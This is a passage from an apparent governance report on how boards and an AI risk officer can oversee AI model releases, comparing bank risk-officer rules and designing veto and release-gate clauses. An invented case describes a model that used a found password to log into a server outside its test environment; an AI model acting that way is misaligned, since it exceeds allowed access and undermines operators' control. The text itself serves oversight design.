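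How members join and leave deserves as much attention. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission settled a privacy case with Facebook, now Meta, and required an independent privacy committee on the board. An independent nominating committee had to choose its members, and only a supermajority of the board could remove them. These rules protect a committee from a chief executive who wants friendlier directors. Facebook accepted them under regulatory pressure, and few founders would adopt them voluntarily.

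Few directors have technical knowledge of AI. The Conference Board found that companies disclosed AI expertise for 2.7% of S&P 500 directors in 2025, up from 1.5% in 2021. Henderson and Smith put the share at 5% in 2026 and found that 37% of companies cite AI experience for at least one director. In the much wider ISS sample of 3,048 companies, 16% had one such director and 128 companies had two or more. ISS calls the single expert a "key-person risk". A lone expert's colleagues have nobody else to tell them when the expert is wrong, and the committee loses its understanding of AI if the expert resigns.

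In PwC's survey, 71% of directors said their board needed stronger AI skills, but only 27% called specialised expertise very important in choosing the next director, compared with 81% for fit with the board's culture. Boards that choose for cultural fit may pass over a person whose job would be to tell colleagues that a launch is unsafe.

How often the committee should meet depends on what the company does. Quarterly meetings are probably enough for a company that buys its AI tools, provided managers can reach the chair between meetings. They are too infrequent for a developer that might train, test and release a model between two meetings. The developer's committee charter could require a meeting before every major release and let any member, or the AI risk officer, call a meeting with a day's notice.

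Some of those meetings should happen without the chief executive. The New York Stock Exchange already requires audit committees to meet separately with managers, internal auditors and outside auditors, because people are reluctant to contradict a boss who is in the room. An AI risk officer needs the same private session. It works best as a fixed item at every meeting, because if the officer has to ask for one, the chief executive will know that something is wrong.

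Federal law also gives audit committees the right to hire their own lawyers and advisers at the company's expense. No such statute covers a technology or safety committee, so the charter has to grant the right and set a budget. At a developer, an outside expert without access to the model can only comment on the company's account of its own tests, so the charter also needs to guarantee access to the model, to the people who tested it and to enough computing power to repeat a test. One or two analysts who work for the committee's chair would also help, because directors otherwise rely on management's staff to tell them which questions to ask.

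The last choice is whether the committee recommends or decides. If it only recommends, the full board votes, and a chief executive who sits on the board can argue against the committee and vote too. If it decides, a release it blocks stays blocked unless the full board overturns the decision. Delaware law lets a board hand most of its powers to a committee of directors, so the choice depends largely on the charter. In a 2024 Glass Lewis survey, 49% of US investors wanted a committee charter or similar document to set out board oversight of AI. AI risk most often goes to the audit committee, but Niemann found that audit committees were less likely than other committees to have AI in their charters.

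### What reaches the committee, and who filters it

Test results usually pass through several people before directors see them. At a developer, engineers run a test and report the results to the AI risk officer, who may report to a council of executives, which sends a summary to the committee. Each of them shortens the account and has reasons to leave out awkward findings.

Morrison reports that 52% of the 130 executives in the Conference Board's survey said their company had a central AI council or steering committee. Another 36% relied on looser coordination between or within departments, and 12% had no formal coordination. At companies with no coordination, probably nobody has the job of collecting AI incidents for the board. A central council gives someone that job, but its members may include the executives who want to launch AI systems. Those executives often teach directors about AI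 as well. In the survey, boards most commonly built their knowledge through discussion at regular meetings (67%) and briefings from managers or experts (49%), followed by outside advisers (42%).

A&O Shearman recommends a recurring agenda item on AI and regular metrics on the most critical uses, and expects that some companies will need new ways to escalate problems. An AI developer's committee needs more detail, including incidents from internal use and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities and of attempts to break the model's safeguards. It should also see changes to the tests or safety thresholds, because a company can pass by making a test easier or moving the threshold.

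If the results arrive the evening before a launch, directors can do little except approve. A charter could, for example, require the full results two weeks before launch and the AI risk officer's written opinion one week before. Directors would also get a quarterly report on models already in use. The officer's opinion should reach the committee unedited, with any reply from the chief executive attached.

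A committee that hears about safety incidents only once a quarter could learn of one long after state officials did. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. These deadlines are a rough guide to how quickly a committee should be told of serious incidents between meetings.

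Urgent reporting works better when the charter lists the events managers must report than when it relies on their judgement. If they must report "significant safety concerns", the person who decides what is significant may have a launch date to meet. The list might include a model reaching a computer outside its test environment, a result that crosses a threshold in the company's published safety framework, or a decision to skip or shorten a planned test. It should also include cases where the AI risk officer objects to a release but the chief executive intends to go ahead.

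## What a charter for an AI risk officer contains

A rule that sends the AI risk officer's objections to the committee does little if the officer has not seen the test results or expects to be fired for objecting. A role charter can address both problems. AI companies rarely publish these charters, so the best examples come from banks, whose regulators have specified for more than a decade what a chief risk officer must be able to do.

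### The rules for a bank's chief risk officer

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors that sets international standards, issued the widest-reaching guidance, *Corporate governance* (2026). Each country applies it as it sees fit. Two regulators oversee large US banks. The Federal Reserve supervises the holding company that owns a bank, and its rule for holding companies with assets of $100 billion or more appears in eCFR's *Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies*. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks themselves and has guidelines for those with $50 billion or more in assets.

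UK regulators hold individual bank managers accountable for risk. A bank's chief risk officer cannot take up the post until the Prudential Regulation Authority, the bank supervisor, approves the appointment, and the bank must file a statement of the officer's responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can penalise the senior manager in charge of that area for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2023 the authority fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 for his part in a failed move to a new IT system that locked many customers out of their accounts. UK banks must also make one senior manager, normally the director who chairs the risk committee, responsible for protecting the risk function's independence.

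| Rules | Independence | Access to the board | Appointment and removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee | In principle no other executive post, and no responsibility for earning revenue | Unrestricted, including meetings without executive directors | Board or risk committee approves both; bank announces a removal publicly |
| Federal Reserve | Pay must be consistent with an objective assessment of risk | Reports directly to both the risk committee and the chief executive | Company must appoint an experienced officer; nothing on removal |
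| OCC | No executive from a business unit may oversee the risk unit | Unrestricted | Board or risk committee approves both |
| UK | A senior manager with no conflicting duties | Direct, where necessary | Regulator approves the appointment; board must approve removal in advance |

The gap in the Federal Reserve's rule could soon matter more. In December 2025 the OCC (2025) proposed to raise its asset threshold for heightened standards from $50 billion to $700 billion. Orrick's *OCC moves to raise asset threshold for heightened oversight* (2026) reports that this would cut the number of banks covered from 38 to eight. Mondaq's *OCC Proposes Higher Threshold For Applying Heightened Standards* gives the drop as 31 to five, probably because it counts banking groups, some of which own several banks. The threshold was still $50 billion in late August 2026.

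If the change goes through, a national bank with $300 billion in assets would no longer be covered by the US provision that requires board approval to dismiss the chief risk officer. The OCC would still expect such a bank to manage risk well, and the Federal Reserve's standards may still apply to its parent, as Mondaq's *OCC Proposes To Raise Threshold For Applying Guidelines Establishing Heightened Standards* notes. But the chief executive could dismiss the officer without breaking either regulator's rules. The largest banks could also be affected, because the OCC asked whether to revise its definition of "independent risk management", which contains the protections on access and removal.

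Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, testified that the Fed is updating its own thresholds too, *US Fed updating regulatory, supervisory thresholds, Bowman says* (Roland, 2026) reported in June. An analyst quoted by Banking Dive estimated that linking the $100 billion threshold to economic growth would raise it to about $140–150 billion. That may change little for chief risk officers, because the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) applies the same reporting line and pay rule to holding companies between $50 billion and $100 billion.

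A rule of 27 August 2026 requires examiners from the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation to tie most formal criticisms of a bank to a material financial risk, not merely to a fault in its procedures, according to National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Rules to Refocus Bank Supervision* (2026). A weak clause in a chief risk officer's terms will probably not meet that test on its own. The UK is also considering lighter rules. In July 2025 the Treasury and regulators proposed reducing the number of senior posts that need advance approval.

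### Purpose, scope and appointment

The weak and strong wordings below are illustrations, not excerpts from real charters, though the weak ones are realistic.

A vague scope clause lets a company move a risky activity outside the officer's reach. If the charter covers "product launches", staff can use a dangerous model internally for months before the officer has any say. The OCC's guidelines avoid a similar gap by treating a unit as part of the business if it earns revenue, cuts costs or supplies technology to other units. By that definition, a team that uses an unreleased model to write the company's code takes risk just as a sales team does. The charter should also cover subsidiaries, since a company could otherwise release a model through one.

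- *Weak (illustration):* "The AI risk officer promotes responsible AI across the company."
- *Strong (illustration):* "This charter covers every model that the company or a subsidiary trains or substantially modifies, from the decision to start training until withdrawal, including use by the company's own staff."

The appointment clause guards against a chief executive who picks a loyal friend or gives the title to someone already running research. The Basel Committee says that a chief operating officer or finance chief should not in principle double as chief risk officer, and that risk managers should not oversee activities they used to run. The second rule is awkward for AI developers, because the people best able to judge a dangerous model have often helped to build one. Banning them would leave the job to people who can't understand the evidence. A reasonable compromise is a waiting period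 before they can oversee their own former projects. A small company may have to combine the risk officer's job with another, which the Basel Committee tolerates if the two roles are compatible. The general counsel would be a better choice than the head of product.

- *Weak (illustration):* "The chief executive appoints the AI risk officer."
- *Strong (illustration):* "The safety committee appoints the AI risk officer after hearing the chief executive's view. The officer holds no other executive post and, for two years, does not review any model that they helped to build."

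### Reporting lines, access and budget

An officer who reports only to an executive in charge of building models depends on that executive to pass bad news to the board. The Basel Committee's guidance calls only for a direct line to the board or its risk committee. The Federal Reserve's requirement that the officer report to both the risk committee and the chief executive is probably better for an AI company, because executives may stop inviting an officer who answers only to part-time directors to the meetings where they settle launch dates. The OCC addresses seniority by placing the head of risk one level below the chief executive.

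- *Weak (illustration):* "The officer reports to the chief technology officer and updates the board as needed."
- *Strong (illustration):* "The officer reports to the chief executive and to the safety committee, attends every executive meeting that discusses a launch, and sees the committee at each of its meetings with no other executive present."

Access clauses prevent the people whose model is under test from choosing what the officer sees. A bank's chief risk officer mostly needs figures, such as the size of a loan or a trading position. An AI risk officer also needs to use the model, because a summary of test results covers only what the testers tried. Wider access makes leaks more likely, since each extra person who can reach a model's weights adds to the risk. The officer can avoid most of that risk by testing models on the company's own secure systems, without taking copies.

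- *Weak (illustration):* "Teams will cooperate with the officer's reasonable requests."
- *Strong (illustration):* "The officer may read all test results, logs and incident reports, and may test any model on the company's secure systems without the consent of the team that built it. Staff may speak to the officer without telling their manager."

"Reasonable" is the word to worry about in the weak version, because the team that receives the request decides what it means.

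A company can follow every other clause of the charter and still leave the officer unable to do the job by cutting the budget. The Basel Committee expects the board or risk committee to approve the chief risk officer's budget. At an AI developer, the officer also needs computing power, because tests compete for the same chips as training and customer use, and those chips are scarcest in the weeks before a launch. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists computing power among the resources that signatories must provide to people responsible for risk.

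- *Weak (illustration):* "The company will provide appropriate resources."
- *Strong (illustration):* "The safety committee approves the officer's annual budget for staff, outside testers and computing power. Management may not cut it or use that computing power for other work without the committee's consent."

### Decision rights and escalation

Without decision rights, all the other clauses produce a well-informed officer whom the chief executive can ignore. This illustration allocates them separately for each of the four points at which a company can stop a system:

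| Decision | Who proposes it | Who may block it | Who may lift the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a major training run | Head of research | AI risk officer | Safety committee |
| Let staff use a new model | Head of research | AI risk officer | Safety committee |
| Release a model or widen access to it | Head of product | AI risk officer | Safety committee |
| Withdraw a released model | AI risk officer | Chief executive, for 24 hours | No one; the committee decides within that time |

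Withdrawal reverses the roles, so that the officer proposes it and it takes effect unless somebody stops it in time.

The Basel Committee also explains why a power to block may be better than a duty to approve. Some banks put the chief risk officer on the committee that approves large loans. An officer who has voted for a loan may hesitate to criticise it a year later, so some banks give the officer only a veto. An AI risk officer who signs every release might also hesitate to report that a released model has become dangerous. But with a veto alone, a model can be released because the officer is ill, overloaded or doesn't speak up. Requiring a written opinion before each decision addresses this problem without making the officer share responsibility for the launch.

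None of the bank rules compared above requires a veto, and the European Banking Authority's guidelines only allow banks to grant one. An AI company that wants its officer to have a veto therefore has to write it into the charter. The OCC's guidelines do say that a bank's written risk framework should include the board's delegations of authority to executives.

- *Weak (illustration):* "The officer advises on the safety of model releases."
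- *Strong (illustration):* "No decision in the table goes ahead without the officer's written opinion. The officer may block a training run, internal use or a release, and only the safety committee may lift the block."

An officer without a veto especially needs a good escalation clause, because a disagreement with the chief executive may otherwise never reach the board. The OCC requires a bank's risk unit to tell both the chief executive and the board when it differs significantly with a business unit over a risk, and to tell the board when it differs with the chief executive. The unit must also report a chief executive who lets business units ignore the bank's risk rules.

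The OCC treats reporting to the board as part of the risk unit's job. An officer who is only permitted to go to the board must decide each time whether to do so, and the chief executive may see it as disloyal. If the charter requires it, the officer can truthfully say there was no choice.

- *Weak (illustration):* "The officer may raise significant concerns with the board where appropriate."
- *Strong (illustration):* "If the officer and the chief executive disagree about a model's risk, the officer must tell the committee's chair in writing within 24 hours. Nobody may edit or delay the message."

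### Records and pay

Record-keeping clauses matter most after something has gone wrong. After the Boeing ruling, an objection made over the phone may not protect the officer or the directors who acted on it. The Federal Reserve requires a bank's risk committee to fully document its proceedings, including its decisions about risk. Company lawyers may resist this because a written warning can be used as evidence against the company. That risk is real, but keeping warnings off paper also makes them easier to ignore.

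- *Weak (illustration):* "The officer keeps appropriate records."
- *Strong (illustration):* "The company secretary keeps every opinion, objection, reply and override for ten years. Nobody may ask the officer to raise an objection only in conversation."

The officer's pay is harder to get right. The Federal Reserve's rule on objective assessment would exclude a bonus that depends on launching on time, but shares are a bigger problem at an AI developer. When OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025, it offered $555,000 a year plus equity. An officer who owns shares in a fast-growing company gains from a successful launch regardless of the bonus plan. Without offering shares, however, a company would struggle to attract people who could earn far more in research. Making the officer wait years to sell the shares helps a little, because a hidden fault is more likely to have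 come to light by then and reduced their value, but it does nothing about harm to people outside the company.

- *Weak (illustration):* "The officer takes part in the executive bonus plan."
- *Strong (illustration):* "The safety committee sets the officer's pay. No part depends on revenue or launch dates, and the officer may not sell shares for five years after receiving them."

### Removal and periodic review

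A chief executive can dismiss an officer who blocks a launch, or get the same result more quietly by moving the officer's staff to another department or giving a new executive the part of the job that covers releases. The Basel Committee addresses both by requiring the board or a board committee to approve "other changes" to the chief risk officer's position as well as dismissal. It also expects a bank to announce a removal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor.

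An AI developer has no equivalent supervisor to hear those reasons, but the committee can hear them if the officer is free to speak. In 2024 OpenAI released former employees from agreements under which they could have lost vested equity for criticising the company. A similar agreement with a risk officer would make a removal clause almost useless. The charter should treat resignations the same way as dismissals, because an officer whom colleagues ignore may resign before anyone needs to dismiss them.

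The officer's protection from dismissal shouldn't be absolute. Some officers will be bad at the job, and a block based on poor evidence can be a good reason to replace one. But someone other than the person whose launch was blocked should make that judgement.

- *Weak (illustration):* "The officer serves at the discretion of the chief executive."
- *Strong (illustration):* "Only the safety committee may dismiss the officer, change the officer's duties or move the officer's staff. It must first hear the officer without the chief executive present. A departing officer may explain the reasons to any director or regulator, and the company announces the departure within five working days."

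Charters go out of date. One written for a chatbot may not mention agents that can act on other companies' computers. The OCC expects the risk unit to review a bank's risk framework at least once a year, and sooner if risks change. A frustrated management team could use a review to trim the officer's powers, so the review clause has to specify who can start one and when its changes take effect.

- *Weak (illustration):* "Management will review this charter from time to time."
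- *Strong (illustration):* "The safety committee reviews this charter every year and after any serious incident or lifted block. The officer comments in writing on each proposed change. No change that reduces the officer's powers applies to a model already under review."

### What ratification adds

Suppose a chief executive issues all eleven strong clauses as company policy, and the officer then blocks a launch. The chief executive can withdraw the policy that evening without breaking any rule. If the board has ratified the charter, the chief executive has to ask the directors to withdraw it. They will probably want to know why the request came in the week of a launch, and their votes will be recorded in the minutes.

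Ratification also gives the officer a channel that the directors created, through which the officer can appeal to them if executives withhold test results or cut the budget. Under a management policy, an officer who calls a director is bypassing their boss.

The directors are on record as having granted the power, so they will have difficulty claiming later that they thought model safety was a matter for management. In the terms of the Delaware cases, they have set up a reporting system, and the remaining danger is that they knowingly ignore its reports. Some directors may therefore prefer a policy the board has not ratified.

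In banking, the Federal Reserve requires the board to approve the risk committee's charter. The OCC expects the board or its risk committee to approve the risk framework, and the audit committee to approve internal audit's charter. Neither regulator requires a separate charter for the chief risk officer, whose powers come mostly from the framework. A ratified charter for an AI risk officer therefore borrows more from internal audit than from the chief risk officer's role, although the two officers' jobs are similar.

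A board that can adopt a charter can amend it at its next meeting, normally by a simple majority. In Delaware, directors can amend it without a meeting if they all agree in writing. Ratification stops a chief executive from acting alone, but a chief executive with the support of most directors can have the board remove the officer's veto between the objection and the launch. A notice period for amendments would slow this down, though the board could vote to delete that too.

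The officer probably can't enforce the charter in court either, since it is an internal document rather than a contract. The protections on pay and dismissal are easier to enforce if they are also in the officer's employment contract, but a successful claim would usually bring money rather than reinstatement, and by then the model would be in use. Publishing the charter is easy and may do more, because employees, customers and investors can then notice if a clause is removed. To make the powers hard for the board itself to remove, the company would have to put them in its certificate of incorporation, which raises legal questions covered in a later section.

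### What AI companies publish

Companies almost never publish full charters for their AI risk officers, and no frontier developer appears to have done so. US stock exchanges make listed companies publish the charters of certain board committees, but no similar rule covers an executive's mandate. Outsiders have to rely on job advertisements and a paragraph or two in each company's safety framework.

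OpenAI's advertisement for its head of preparedness described someone who would lead the company's testing for dangerous capabilities, guide how colleagues interpret the results and make sure those results inform launch decisions. It did not mention a power to block a launch. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, an internal group of safety staff made recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decided, and the board could reverse the decision. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, whom a later section examines, has had a part in approving launches.

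The US government has published more detailed decision rights for its own officials. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to appoint chief AI officers and to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" uses of AI, such as those that affect people's rights or safety. An agency must stop a use that does not comply unless its chief AI officer grants a written waiver, which the officer can revoke at any time. A noncompliant use therefore stops if the officer does nothing, whereas a company with a simple veto can deploy a model unless the officer objects.

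The same officials, however, are supposed to promote AI across their agencies. A bank would have the same conflict if it made its head of lending the chief risk officer, an appointment the Basel Committee's guidance would rule out. Companies' published clauses for AI risk roles also seldom specify who sets the officer's pay or who can dismiss them, so an outsider can sometimes learn who decides on a release but not whether that person could refuse one without risking their pay or job.

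## How a veto over deployment works, from trigger to override

A charter that gives an AI risk officer "the power to stop a release" may let the officer stop a launch until the directors meet, or only until the chief executive overrules the officer by email. Vellante (2026), in *The AI control gap*, asks who gets to decide when there is enough evidence to call an AI system safe, and argues that the decision needs independent oversight and enforceable authority. Inside a company, who decides depends on what happens when the officer and the chief executive disagree.

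### Five degrees of authority

The weakest power is advice, which the chief executive may ignore or not even read before launching. Under mandatory consultation, the launch has to wait until the officer has given a written opinion and the chief executive has answered it, though the answer can be a rejection. A timed hold lets the officer alone stop a launch for a fixed period, say three working days, after which the chief executive may go ahead. A veto that only the board can override lasts until the directors, or a committee acting for them, vote to lift it. The strongest power is a veto that no one else in the company can override, so it ends only when the officer lifts it.

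| Officer's authority | Who decides last | What a disagreement costs the chief executive | What it costs the officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Chief executive | Nothing, unless the advice is in writing and the launch goes badly | Some goodwill |
| Mandatory consultation | Chief executive | A signed explanation | A full opinion, written to a deadline, that may change nothing |
| Timed hold | Chief executive, when the time runs out | A few days' delay | Credibility, if the extra days turn up nothing |
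| Veto the board can override | The board or its committee | Asking the directors for permission, and perhaps losing | A defeat in front of the directors |
| Veto no one can override | The officer | The launch | Sole blame for a wrong refusal |

Disagreements have more serious consequences for both people when an officer has stronger powers. A mistaken adviser may waste a few hours of someone's time, but an officer who alone keeps a safe model off the market for two months costs the company two months of sales, and everyone knows who made the decision. Some officers will block less often as a result. A later section covers their incentives.

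The strongest veto also leaves nobody able to correct a mistaken officer. An outside body could hear appeals, but AI developers have no obvious one. Vellante points out that the White House Accord does not create a public authority with mandatory access to the companies or penalties for those that break their commitments. Directors could also get around the veto by dismissing the officer or rewriting the charter, so its strength depends on how well the officer is protected from the board. The next section considers whether a Delaware board may lawfully limit its own power in this way.

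### A model flagged on Thursday

In an invented case, a company plans to release a model to all its customers at 9 a.m. on Monday. At 4 p.m. on Thursday, a tester reports that in 3 of 40 long coding tasks the model found a password in a file and used it to log in to a server outside its test environment. The head of research blames whoever left the password there, but the AI risk officer thinks the model shouldn't have used it regardless. Three failures in 40 tasks are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 20%, and a rerun with 400 tasks won't finish until noon on Tuesday, after the planned launch. At 5 p.m. on Thursday the officer objects to the launch, but the chief executive wants to go ahead.

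| Officer's authority | Monday, 9 a.m. | If the rerun clears the model | If the rerun confirms the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Launch | Nothing lost | Customers have had the model for 27 hours |
| Mandatory consultation | Launch, after a written reply to the officer | Nothing lost | The same 27 hours, with the chief executive's reasons on file |
| Timed hold of three working days | No launch | Launch on Wednesday, two days late | The hold lapses at 5 p.m. on Tuesday and the chief executive may launch |
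| Veto the board can override | Launch only if the directors lift the block over the weekend | Launch on Wednesday, if they did not | The block stands, if they did not lift it |
| Veto no one can override | No launch | The officer lifts the block and the launch is two days late | No launch until the officer is satisfied |

Customers would see no difference on Monday between advice and consultation, but the chief executive would face a different decision over the weekend. A chief executive who has to sign a statement that the password was the tester's fault, before the rerun has finished, may choose to wait two days instead.

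The hold works here only because the charter counts it in working days. A 72-hour hold imposed at 5 p.m. on Thursday would expire at 5 p.m. on Sunday, 16 hours before the launch and before the rerun finished. A hold of three working days lasts until 5 p.m. on Tuesday, five hours after the results arrive.

On Monday, the board veto could turn out to be weaker than the hold. Suppose the chief executive calls the directors together on Saturday. With results from only 40 tasks and a plausible story about a password, they vote to lift the block, and the model goes out on time. Under a hold that only the officer can end early, the model would have had to wait for the rerun. By Tuesday evening the veto would be stronger, because the hold has lapsed and the chief executive may release the model despite now knowing that it breaks into servers. A charter can avoid both problems by combining the two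 powers. For three working days only the officer could lift the block, which would then become a veto that the board can override.

Two failures in the 400 tasks would be a harder result for the officer with the strongest veto. That rate, half of one per cent, might be a tolerable risk for a model with good monitoring but not for one that thousands of companies will run unattended. Directors are at least accountable to shareholders for such a choice, but here the officer has to make it alone.

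### What the European Banking Authority allows

The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, set out a model for this kind of veto in its 2021 guidelines on internal governance for banks. The guidelines allow a bank to give its head of risk a veto over decisions taken below the management body, such as approving a loan or setting a limit. The bank must then specify what the veto covers, how people can escalate or appeal against it, and how the management body is involved.

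A revised edition now replaces that text. It applies from two months after publication in all EU languages, according to A&O Shearman's *European Banking Authority Publishes Final Revised Guidelines On Internal Governance* (2026). None of the five key changes it lists concerns the veto, so the provision has probably survived, but a bank drafting a veto now should check the final wording. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the EBA expects firms to make every effort to comply.

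"Below the management body" limits the veto tightly, because "management body" is the EU term for a bank's board, including both the executives who direct the bank and the directors who supervise them. A head of risk with this veto can stop a loan approved by a lending manager, but not one approved by the executive board. In that case, the head of risk can only argue against the decision or take it to the supervising directors. The new edition may narrow the veto further. According to A&O Shearman, the management function now includes anyone who effectively directs the business, which would leave fewer decisions below the management body.

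An AI company that copied the EBA's formula would have a veto that covered the head of product's decisions but not the chief executive's. In the invented case, the chief executive could avoid the officer's veto by making the launch decision personally. The scope clause therefore has to name the decision, for example "release of any new model to customers", and apply no matter who makes it.

The EBA's *Consultation Paper on draft amended Guidelines on internal governance* (2025) keeps accountability for decisions with the business units and ultimately with the management body, even when the risk function takes part in them. At an AI company, the same rule would leave the head of product answerable for a bad launch that the officer with the veto failed to stop. Without such a rule, product teams might treat the officer's silence as permission and stop looking for problems themselves.

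### The release gate, step by step

A release gate is a point that a model can't pass until a named person or body has reviewed specified evidence and agreed. Gates usually fail because somebody finds a way around them, so each step needs a rule against the most likely evasion. The time limits and percentages below are illustrations.

The trigger determines which models reach the gate. It is the easiest step to evade, since a model that never reaches the gate needs nobody's approval. A company can avoid review by splitting a release into updates that each fall below the threshold. Suppose the charter requires a review whenever a new version scores at least 10% higher than the old one on a test of hacking skill. Three successive updates of 6% each would never trigger a review, but together they would leave the model 19% above the version the officer last saw. Comparing each version with the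 last one that passed the gate, rather than the last one released, prevents this. Adding new tools should also trigger a review, because a model that gains the ability to browse the web or run code can do things its earlier tests did not cover.

A company can also release a model to a few customers at a time. This is often the safest way to launch, and Anthropic did it openly when it started Mythos with a small group of partners. But a company evades the veto if it gets the officer's approval for a release to 20 partners and then uses that approval to extend access to 20,000 customers. Each expansion of access needs its own review and approval.

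If the charter's veto covers only "launches", a company can avoid it by calling the release a preview, a beta or a research programme. A better trigger is access by anyone outside the team that built and tested the model, whatever the release is called. This also covers internal deployment, which can put a model on thousands of staff computers and give it access to its successor's source code.

Banks have a comparable problem with new financial products. The EBA draft requires each bank to have a product approval policy that defines "new product" and "significant changes". The risk function must clearly see how new products spread across the business, and it can require a change to an existing product to go through the full approval process. This last power is the most useful for an AI company, because otherwise the team shipping an update also decides whether it is minor.

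The officer then receives an evidence file containing the test results, the safeguards, the incidents so far and a list of any tests the company skipped. The simplest way to undermine the review is to deliver this file late, because an officer who receives 300 pages on Friday evening for a Monday launch will skim them. If the charter starts the review period only when the file is complete, and restarts it when important new results arrive, a late file delays the launch. The file also has to identify the exact version tested, because developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before release, and the results may describe a version that customers will never use.

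A threshold changed after testing is harder to spot than a late file. A company might set a limit of 20% on a test of a dangerous capability, see its model score 24%, and then decide the limit should have been 30%. It could also keep the limit and change the test so that the model scores lower, for instance by giving it fewer attempts. Some changes are legitimate, because testers do find mistakes in their tests. The rule should require the company to set the limits and the test design before the first result comes in, and to send any later change to the board committee with the old and new results side by side.

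Even fixed limits can miss a danger. The EBA tells banks to be fully aware of the limitations of their models and metrics and to use expert judgement too. It also wants the risk function's input on new products to cover a variety of scenarios. An AI risk officer needs the same latitude to block a model that passes every test, provided the written decision explains why.

The deadline for the officer's decision can favour either side, depending on what happens when the officer misses it. If a missed deadline counts as approval, the product team gains from sending files when the officer is overloaded or on holiday. If it counts as refusal, the officer can block a launch without giving a reason. A fairer rule sends the case to the committee automatically when the deadline passes and keeps the model blocked until the committee acts. Neither side then gains much from delay, and a committee that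 receives several such cases will learn that the officer needs more staff.

The officer's written decision should state which version and use it covers, whether the officer approves or blocks, and what evidence would change the answer. In the Thursday case, the officer would lift the block if the 400-task rerun found no unauthorised logins. A vague block ("further assurance needed") gives the product team nothing to work on and makes the officer look obstructive.

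Conditional approval is the weak point of this step, because it lets a company launch and promise to fix the problem later, when nobody has much reason to hurry. The company should therefore meet any conditions before release. If the officer accepts a condition that the company can only meet afterwards, such as monitoring real use for a month, the decision should name the person responsible and the date the approval expires. Under a comparable rule in the EBA draft, a bank's decision to launch a new product should clearly identify the unit and individuals responsible, and the bank should not begin until it has the resources to manage the risks.

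A notice then goes to the board committee. A chief executive who hears of the block first could persuade the officer to withdraw it before the directors learn of it. The chief executive may have a good argument, but the committee should be able to judge it. The notice should therefore go to the committee's chair and the chief executive at the same time, and the officer should have to explain any withdrawal in writing.

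### Rules for the override vote

A chief executive who wants to go ahead despite a veto has to ask for a vote, and the details of that vote largely determine how strong the veto is. The chief executive and any other executive director who supported the launch should not vote on it. The directors who vote should read the officer's full decision before the meeting, and should hear from the officer without the chief executive present.

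A charter might require 24 hours' notice of a vote to lift the block, to make it harder for a chief executive to call the meeting when the most sceptical directors are unavailable. It might also require a quorum of independent directors. If there is no quorum, or the vote is tied, the block stays. If the block lifted instead, a launch could go ahead because directors were absent.

Requiring a two-thirds majority instead of a simple majority often adds no protection on a small committee. Both rules require two votes on a committee of three and three votes on a committee of four. They first differ at five members, where two-thirds means four votes instead of three. Small committees that want a higher bar need unanimity or a second vote by the full board.

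The directors can also approve a restricted release. In the Thursday case, they might release the model for ordinary chat on Monday but keep it from running tasks on its own until the rerun is finished. This is often the sensible outcome, and the officer should confirm that the restriction works. An override should apply only to the version and use the directors voted on, because otherwise a vote about one model can be used to justify releasing later ones.

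A chief executive can also get a block lifted by asking repeatedly. Directors who vote to keep a block on Saturday may give way the following Thursday because they are tired of the subject, so the charter should allow a second vote only when there is new evidence, such as the rerun's results. A competitor's launch would not justify a second vote, because it has no bearing on whether the model is safe.

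The last step is the record, which should contain the evidence file, the officer's decision, the chief executive's reply, the votes and the directors' reasons. Companies can weaken the record by putting lawyers in the meeting and treating the whole discussion as confidential legal advice, so it helps to keep the decision and its factual basis in a separate document.

The company can also use its records to check its own judgement. The EBA draft calls for a bank's risk function to regularly compare actual outcomes with its earlier estimates, and a committee could do the same for every block and override. If the harm the officer predicted failed to occur after six overrides in a row, the officer may be too cautious, although the company may also have been lucky. The check works less well for blocks, because nobody learns what a blocked model would have done to the company's customers.

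### When a request for more data counts as a veto

Most disagreements probably never reach a vote. The officer says that the evidence file is incomplete and asks for another test rather than blocking the launch. The test delays the launch by two weeks. The company's records show no veto, so directors who count vetoes could conclude that the officer and the product team always agree.

Both sides may prefer this arrangement. The chief executive avoids a formal block, the record of which might later be read in court, and the officer avoids a confrontation. The arrangement may produce good decisions, but it hides how often the officer slows a launch and how often they give up. It also lets a company exaggerate, for example by saying that its risk officer has delayed five launches when the officer only asked for five tests that were already scheduled.

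Whether to count a delay depends on two questions:

- Would the model have launched on the planned date without the officer's request?
- Could the chief executive have refused the request and launched anyway?

If the launch would have slipped anyway, because engineers were late or a data centre was down, the officer's request did not cause the delay and should not count as evidence of a veto. If the request did cause the delay but the chief executive was free to refuse it, the officer's advice worked, but this does not show that the officer had a veto. If the chief executive could not refuse, the request was a hold, whatever the company calls it. The same distinction matters for the delays at OpenAI described in a later section.

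It can be hard to establish afterwards whether a delay was a formal block, a hold or an accepted request, because people who agreed to wait rarely record whether they felt free to refuse. A log kept at the time would help if it recorded who made each request, why, how many days it delayed the launch and whether the chief executive could have refused. The company could then report the three separately and could not present one as another.

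Requests for more testing need a limit, because an officer who keeps asking for one more test can block a deployment indefinitely without justifying it to the board. A charter could allow one request, with a delay of up to ten working days, and treat any further request as a formal block that goes to the committee. The product team should also be able to ask for a formal block, because a written refusal it can appeal may be better for it than a third round of testing.

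If the head of product expects the officer to object and drops a feature before proposing it, the veto has stopped the feature, but there is no request or block to record. An effective veto may stop many features this way, so a low count of blocks, on its own, can mean either that product teams respect the officer or that they ignore the approval requirement.

### Pulling a released system

In the Thursday case, suppose the officer could only advise, and the model went out on Monday. At noon on Tuesday the rerun confirms that it breaks into servers. A power to block releases is no use by then, because the model is already out. The officer could refuse to approve the next update, but that would leave the faulty version running.

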